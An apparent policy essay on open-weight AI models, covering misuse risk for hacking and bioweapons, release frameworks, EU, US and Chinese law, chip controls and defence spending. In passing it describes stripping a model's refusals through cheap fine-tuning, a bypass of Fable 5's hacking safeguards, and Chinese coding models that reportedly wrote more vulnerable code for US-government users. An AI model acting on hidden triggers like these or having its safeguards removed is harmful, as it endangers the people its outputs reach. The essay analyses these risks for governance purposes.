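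Biological attacks are rarer. Alexander is reassured that most bioterrorists are incompetent. Wikipedia lists biological attacks by non-state groups, and the median one killed nobody. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. At that earlier stage, an anthrax mailing might kill two people instead of one, and the government would panic.

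Going from twice to about a thousand times as effective takes nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, the government would have three years in which to receive a warning. Suppose that attackers make a attempts a year in that period, that investigators trace a share s of them to an open model, and that the period lasts T years. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one recognised warning is:

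1 − e^(−a × s × T)

Suppose there is one attempt every two years and every attempt is traced. The chance of a warning is then 78% if the period lasts three years, but only 39% if it lasts one. If there are two attempts a year and half are traced, the chance is 63% over one year. These figures are invented, but they show why fast improvement in AI or poor investigation could leave no warning.

Alexander acknowledges that there might be no attack in the interval, but argues that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. More frequent attacks would raise the chance of a warning. Hacking is a less reliable warning, because a government might respond with rules about software security and do nothing about biology.

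An attacker's effectiveness may also not rise smoothly. If he lacks one essential step, his weapon may fail completely until a model supplies that step. His first successful attack could then be very large, with no smaller disaster before it.

The argument also requires a response that still works after the weights have spread. A ban could stop new releases but not delete private copies. It would also come too late to keep open models from surpassing the one that caused the disaster. If criminals used an eight-month-old model, developers would already have published eight months of newer ones.

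A late ban could still help against hacking, because defenders could use better closed models to fix software flaws while the open ones stopped improving. It might help less against pathogens, because copies of a model already in circulation might stay dangerous for years. Waiting is therefore a poor gamble for biology, even if it is a reasonable one for hacking. Alexander leaves some room for treating the two risks differently, since he doesn't object to otherwise good policies that happen to limit open weights. Mandatory biology tests before release could be such a policy.

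Nothing in 2026 has properly tested his prediction. The attack on Hugging Face came from closed models, and nobody has shown that open ones caused the wave of software flaws disclosed in October. In November the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it had not restricted the models (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Without an attack traced to an open model, alarm has evidently not been enough to bring about a ban, though a serious attack might be.

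### Disagreements about facts

The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree partly about how much harm open release adds. Amodei wants to answer this by testing models before release, but such tests mostly measure what a model can do, not whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Researchers could learn more by giving the same open model to teams that attack and defend realistic networks, including some whose owners patch slowly.

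The signatories should become more cautious if investigators trace serious break-ins to criminals who needed an open model to carry them out. Amodei should become less worried if defenders with open models consistently fix flaws faster than attackers exploit them, or if independent teams fail to strip a model's safeguards despite a long, well-funded effort. In biology, a large trial finding that an unrestricted open model helped people much more than closed services did would be a strong reason to withhold similar models. Finding no such difference among novices would be only partly reassuring.

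How far open models lag also matters to both sides. A wider gap would make Brockman's advice easier to follow, but if open models catch up, defenders lose the head start that OpenAI is counting on.

### Disagreements about values

People who agreed on every estimate of risk and benefit could still disagree about release. Alexander accepts the risk of hacks that cost billions of dollars, partly because open weights may be the only way for people to own an AI model outright. Cato strongly values freedom from government control. Someone who cares most about preventing mass death might oppose release over even a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic, whatever the benefits.

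Both sides of the debate can appeal to equality. Cheap open models help a small clinic that can't afford the best closed service, but the same clinic may be less able than a bank to survive a cyberattack. Companies that save money with an open model don't compensate the people harmed when someone else misuses it. Evidence can show who gains and who loses, but people still have to decide whether the result is fair.

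### What one country can achieve

Restricting releases in one country helps only until someone elsewhere publishes an equally capable model. At present, an American ban on publishing weights would hardly slow attackers, because the best Chinese open models are ahead of the best American ones. A ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect law-abiding companies, as Amodei argues. Either ban would disadvantage American users and add very little to their security.

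That would change if an American developer were about to publish a model well ahead of every Chinese one, because withholding it could then delay attackers by months. It would also change if Chinese developers or their government began to withhold dangerous models, because an American release could then undo the effect of their restraint. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks but then published it, which is only weak evidence that a Chinese company will withhold a dangerous model.

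Governments can also restrict what people need to train and run models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Amodei favors restricting chips, and political support for that grew in November. Huang resigned that month in a scandal over his ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset and returned 11 days later, and Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties pushed for stricter controls. Fewer chips would probably slow the training of stronger Chinese models. But Chinese developers publish weights partly because they are short of chips, so chip controls might make Chinese models weaker without making them less open.

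Amodei accepts that safety tests would have to be global to be effective, and that China would have to take part. He thinks cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. A pathogen can spread back to the country that published the model, which gives every government a reason to restrict AI's ability to help make one, even while they compete over other AI capabilities.

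## What rules and release procedures could work?

Governments have no common rule for identifying models that are too dangerous to publish, even when they agree that some are. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues observed that one company can publish, with hardly any testing, a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. Since then developers have written more detailed procedures, and laws in Europe and the United States have begun to cover some open releases. Most of these procedures and laws depend on a developer that is willing to cooperate or that a government can punish. They are much weaker when someone abroad publishes a capable model.

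### The procedure from Concordia AI and Z.ai

Tse and colleagues' November 2026 framework has six stages. A developer lists what could go wrong (risk identification), decides what would be unacceptable (risk thresholds), tests the model (risk analysis) and uses the results to choose a form of release (risk evaluation). It also reduces the risks it found (risk mitigation) and decides who is responsible for each task (risk governance).

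The stages come from a companion framework for advanced AI in general. Many of its precautions assume the developer can check customers' identities, filter requests or withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues checked each stage for precautions that fail once the weights are public, and moved most of the work to before release.

They keep both the companion framework's red lines and its "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. But they want an open-weight model to count as crossing a line at a lower level of tested ability than a closed model would, and they use four dimensions to explain why.

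The deployment environment is where people use the model and who oversees them. A developer that keeps the weights private can set the same conditions for every customer, whereas hospitals, banks and criminals may all run a downloaded model under different conditions.

The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks, from skilled developers with one machine, professional teams that can fully retrain a model, and actors with resources like those of the model's developer. A closed service can try to exclude some of these groups, but all of them can download openly released weights.

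Enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards. For an open-weight model, the developer has to estimate what the model could do after further training by a well-resourced attacker, which may be much more than the released version can do.

Societal resilience is how well people can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example by patching software or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses the threshold when the other three dimensions together exceed what society can absorb.

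Tse and colleagues give no scale for any of this and recommend an overall judgement. This avoids false precision, since nobody can measure a society's resilience to hackers exactly, but two developers could follow the framework in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The framework also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", although published weights reach every society at once. A developer that judges its own country's banks to be well defended has learned very little about a water company elsewhere that runs on outdated computers.

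The evaluation places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, provided the risk is acceptable even from copies that others have modified. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The yellow zone covers risks that are tolerable only with precautions. If a closed model falls in this zone, the developer can sell access to it and monitor customers. With an open-weight model, the developer can offer access through its own service, let approved researchers download the weights, or release the weights in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

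Staged release gives people time to test the model and prepare for it, but it lowers the risk of the final stage only if they use that time well.

The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only light checks. This saves effort, but open models could grow more dangerous every year and still get light checks as long as closed models improved faster. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review periodically whether the accumulated risk calls for a different threshold.

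### What a developer has to prove

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which a model becomes more open as its developer shows that it is safe. They would allow publication only with credible evidence that the risks can be effectively mitigated, and they reject commercial pressure and precedent as reasons to publish. Tse and colleagues propose a less strict rule, under which a developer weighs the added risk against the added benefit. They expect developers with different risk tolerances to decide differently.

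The stricter standard may be impossible to meet. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive tests, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. If a well-funded company can't rule this out for a closed model, the proposal in *Beyond the Binary*, taken literally, would stop nearly every open release near the frontier. Its supporters may accept that, but better tests alone probably won't make those releases possible again.

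Zhang's own proposal is for developers to describe the attacker before they test the model, and it works under either standard. He compares it to medical trials, where researchers commit to a method of analysis before they see the data. A developer that has written down "a professional team with six months" can't decide afterwards to consider only amateurs. This method improves the evidence for a release decision, but Zhang leaves open how much risk is acceptable and how a staged release should work.

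### Applying the four dimensions to one model

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is strong at hacking and runs on two rented chips. The figures in this example are invented. The release version builds a working exploit in 3% of test tasks. When the developer removes the refusals and trains it further on old exploits, the rate rises to 9%. The developer's limit for a closed model is 10%.

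A developer that tested only the release version would see a wide safety margin. But the relevant figure for enabling capability is 9%, which leaves almost no margin. This is made worse because two chips are cheap to rent and nobody will monitor most of the people who use them.

For the threat source, suppose that 20 professional teams can modify the model, and that each attacks ten targets a year with a 9% success rate:

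20 × 10 × 0.09 = 18 successful attacks

Now suppose that one of the teams posts its modified copy online. If 5,000 less skilled people each attack two targets with a 1% success rate, they add:

5,000 × 2 × 0.01 = 100 successful attacks

Most of the harm comes from people who could not have removed the safeguards themselves. An analysis of only the professional teams would have missed about 85% of the harm.

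Societal resilience is a weak safeguard. Large software companies may take only weeks to fix the flaws the model can find, but many of their customers will install the fixes months later or never.

The model therefore belongs in the yellow zone if it crosses no red line. It does not qualify for the green zone, even though it would pass the developer's test for a closed release. The developer should keep the weights private, sell access through a monitored service and give security teams early access. It should also say what must happen before it releases the weights, such as software maintainers fixing most of the serious flaws the model has found. A fixed date would be a poor substitute for such a condition, because it could pass before the flaws are fixed.

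If a rival then publishes an equally capable model, the developer could probably publish too under Tse and colleagues' approach, which treats the added risk as minimal when a model only provides what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Özcan and colleagues would still want evidence that the safeguards work. The first approach better reflects how little withholding this one model would achieve. But if every developer follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

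### The European Union's rules

Some of the decisions that these frameworks leave to developers are now subject to law.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Covered, with a partial exemption |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Covered above a computing threshold |
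| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Covered for large developers |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | Covered when used in a public service in China |

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for the companies that build on their models. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model and if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data.

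Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it requires some commercial users to obtain separate permission. The licences for the full GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both have such conditions, so these models probably fall outside the exemption. GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT licence and could qualify.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The exemption exists mainly because publishing a model gives regulators and customers much of the information that the paperwork would have given them. But publishing a model does not protect people from an attacker who uses it, so developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public.

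The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the computing used in training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for any one token. If a model with 750 billion weights uses 40 billion of them per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, C is about 7 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

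The same is probably true of gpt-oss-120b. Its training took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate in practice, the total was about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training computation was a reasonable first way to guess which models would be dangerous, but a developer can now build a strong model without reaching the limit.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Designation is the better tool for a model like the one in the example. But officials need time to evaluate a model, and people can copy the weights within hours of publication.

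Chinese and American developers have to comply too if they offer their models in the EU. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. If the weights are already public, such an order could get the model removed from websites and commercial products in Europe, though not from private computers.

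### When someone who changes a model becomes responsible for it

Under the EU's rules, as Tse and colleagues describe them, a company that modifies a model becomes its "provider" if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a modification meets this threshold if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

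For a model like gpt-oss-120b, a third would be 700,000 chip-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's researchers spent about $4,400 on computing to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals. Anyone who did the same and released the result would almost certainly not become a provider under this test, even though the change could make the model far more dangerous.

The test rightly spares a software firm that fine-tunes a model on customs forms from obligations meant for the largest developers, but it also exempts people who remove a model's safeguards, because doing so takes so little computing. A better rule would add a separate obligation for anyone who knowingly distributes a version with its safeguards removed, with an exception for security research. Enforcing it against anonymous uploaders would be hard, but websites that host the files would have a clear reason to take them down.

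### American law

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Zhang notes that the NTIA and the UK AI Security Institute both recognised restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that neither country has a clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

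President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in favour of openness. It encouraged open-source and open-weight models and left the decision to publish to the developer. It also directed CAISI to evaluate advanced models, including Chinese ones, for national security risks. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are evaluations of this kind, but CAISI has no power to stop a developer from releasing a model.

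California's SB 53 counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, because its definition includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's law will require large developers to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours.

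These laws would produce useful information about a large American open release. They probably wouldn't cover gpt-oss-120b, which was trained with about a thirtieth of the computation needed to meet California's definition. California's law also doesn't require a developer to get permission before publishing a model, so a company that disclosed its tests and followed its own plan could still release a dangerous one.

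A licensing law would face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections in case they do. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read a file of weights that way, which is a good argument for treating weights differently. Still, a law with clear criteria, quick decisions and a right of appeal would be more likely to survive in court and fairer to developers.

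### China's position

Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, the state gives equal weight to development and security. Özcan and colleagues found that the measures deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with dangerous abilities. They apply to services for the public in China, so they don't protect against a foreigner who downloads Chinese weights to attack a foreign hospital.

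A Chinese standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance that addresses the problem more directly. Tse and colleagues report that the committee asks model developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of the risks and specify prohibited uses. The guidance is not a law, and listing prohibited uses does not stop someone who intends to ignore the list.

Webster is sure that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights if it wanted to, so he infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because people in China have to pass several identity checks to reach a large audience online, whether or not they use AI. He thinks AI hacking could change their minds if it threatened Chinese interests. If he is right, foreign governments are more likely to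 persuade Beijing with evidence that Chinese banks and power stations are at risk than with complaints about damage to their own.

### The American suspension of June 2026

The United States has already tried cutting off foreign access to advanced models, though closed ones. On 12 June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. The order covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Khawam recounts.

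The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular advanced model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for hacking. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls on 30 June after working with the company for two weeks, and that Anthropic restored access.

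Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers the day after the suspension and published the weights three days later. It must have trained the model well before the American order, so the timing was probably a lucky coincidence. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that the suspension had raised concerns about the reliability of American AI services.

Inc. Russia reported that GLM-5.2 ranked second only to Fable 5 on a leaderboard for building the visible parts of websites. But on a test of building whole software projects, it scored 48.9, compared with 69.7 for Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept available throughout. Foreign customers who needed the best remaining model for long tasks could therefore still buy it from Anthropic. The number who switched to GLM-5.2 is unknown.

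The order closed the service within hours, which no government could have done with published weights. But it affected many more people than the government intended, cutting off Americans too, including those who used the models to defend their systems. It could not stop foreigners from getting GLM-5.2 either. A country can deny others its newest closed model for a while, but doing so without warning also gives honest customers a reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

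### Restrictions on companies that use foreign models

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model more dangerous than GLM-5.3. An American or European government can't order the company to keep the weights private, so it has to act on people and businesses under its jurisdiction.

The US government has mostly avoided broad bans. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) found that by October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to its Entity List over distillation. American companies need a licence to export controlled technology to organisations on that list. Z.ai had been on it since January 2025 for other reasons, but still published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans could still download them. Export rules apply to what leaves the United States, so they do little to keep foreign models out.

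Zhou reports that Washington has relied on narrower measures, including bans on government purchases. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. An agency that avoids such models reduces its exposure to insecure code and hidden behaviour, but not to hackers who use the models.

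The disclosure rule that officials discussed in November would have similar limits. Reuters reported that companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, would have to disclose that use on their websites. Airbnb replied that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers that keep the data separate. Customers would learn very little about their risk from a notice that named the model but not this arrangement.

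### Duties on websites and cloud companies

Tse and colleagues expect much of the oversight after a release to fall to the websites that distribute weights and the companies that run models for others. A website could take down copies that users have stripped of safeguards, or check the identity of anyone who downloads the most capable models. This would stop some casual misuse. But a model published in China would remain available on Chinese sites such as ModelScope, and people can exchange files directly. Tse and colleagues also warn that restrictions on an original model often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version.

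Rules for cloud companies are more promising for the largest models, because running GLM-5.3, for example, takes about ten expensive chips. A government could require cloud companies to verify and record the identity of anyone who rents that much computing power. It would not have to let the companies see what customers do, and letting them would defeat one of the main reasons for using open weights. Identity checks alone would make attacks easier to trace, and the risk of being traced deters some attackers.

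These checks would miss attackers who buy their own chips, rent them in a country without such rules, or break into someone else's machines. They would also become less useful as smaller models improved, so a government that wants them should introduce them while the most dangerous models still need a rack of servers.

### Limits on computing power

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them from data centres in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close this gap in its chip controls with an interim rule that restricts sales to such data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

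In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), an economist says the rule will make training advanced models more expensive for Chinese companies. The economist also called it "great news" for Chinese chipmakers, which now have their home market to themselves. The policy analyst Paul Triolo told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that domestic makers can't meet demand, but that this could start to change in 2027.

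If so, chip controls would delay the next dangerous Chinese model by some months or years, and the delay would shrink as Chinese factories improved. Defenders could use that time. The controls have no effect on weights that are already public, which criminals can run on chips anywhere. Chinese developers would also still decide whether to publish the models they managed to train.

### Agreements between governments

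An agreement would address that decision directly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest. Their report on research priorities had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Alibaba, Shanghai AI Lab, OpenAI and Anthropic. The contributors' agreement covers research and does not commit any government to restricting releases, but any rule that did would need common tests.

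Violations of a promise not to publish certain models would be easier to detect than violations of most arms control agreements. Inspectors would struggle to find out what a country was training in secret, but other governments would notice if one of its companies put the weights on a public website. They could then respond, for example by withdrawing from the agreement or restricting trade.

The United States and China could not get published weights back, so their agreement would have to prevent the first violation. It should cover testing before publication and security against theft, as well as publication. It would also have to be narrow. China is unlikely to give up the influence it gains from open models in general, and the United States is unlikely to trust a Chinese promise about hacking tools that both countries' spies want. A promise to withhold models that substantially help people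 make pathogens would require much less of each side, since neither could keep an epidemic out.

### Antitrust relief in return for open models

American AI companies have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving this protection only to companies that promise to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators have checked each one for risk. It wants these releases to make Chinese models less attractive.

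A predictable schedule for releasing American open models would help businesses that now build on Chinese models partly because American releases are rare and irregular. American open models can also be more secure. CAISI reported that in its 2025 tests, gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A hospital that processes its records with an open model would probably be better off with an American one.

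The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. For programming, that range may not exist, because the skills customers want also help people break into computer systems. If the evaluators asked only whether an American model was more dangerous than the latest Chinese one, they would approve it and overall risk would keep rising. If they deliberately retrained the model and then tested it against a fixed limit, they might reject the models customers wanted.

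The law should therefore let a company keep its antitrust protection when evaluators reject a model. Otherwise companies would have a strong financial reason to find more forgiving evaluators. Even a well-designed trade would do little about a dangerous model from abroad, as would Hedlin's proposed payments for safer American models.

### Investment in defence

Better defences help no matter who published the model, where the attackers live or whether they stole the weights. Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate part of their research agenda in 2026 because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Their priorities include faster patching of critical infrastructure, shared reporting of serious AI-enabled attacks and worldwide screening of DNA orders.

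To defend against hacking, the most useful spending would probably go to organisations that can't defend themselves. Large browser makers already find and fix flaws quickly. A government could pay maintainers of widely used free software to review the AI-generated vulnerability reports they now receive. It could also help hospitals and water companies replace equipment that no longer receives updates, and pay for their security staff to use strong closed models. This would leave fewer vulnerable targets by the time an open model could exploit them.

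Screening DNA orders works best when it is compulsory, because otherwise an attacker can order from a company that doesn't screen. The 2025 AI Action Plan proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy only from companies that screen. That would give suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it would not cover private buyers without federal funding. A law covering every supplier would close that gap within one country. An international agreement on screening would be easier to reach than one on AI, because no government gains influence by selling pathogen DNA to unvetted buyers.

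Defence is slow and expensive, and some attacks will succeed anyway. It can't justify publishing a model that could help cause a pandemic, because even good screening and stockpiles might fail once. But defence is the measure most likely to reduce the damage from hacking tools that a foreign company will publish whatever anyone else decides. Delaying the release through other measures helps more if people use the time to patch their systems.
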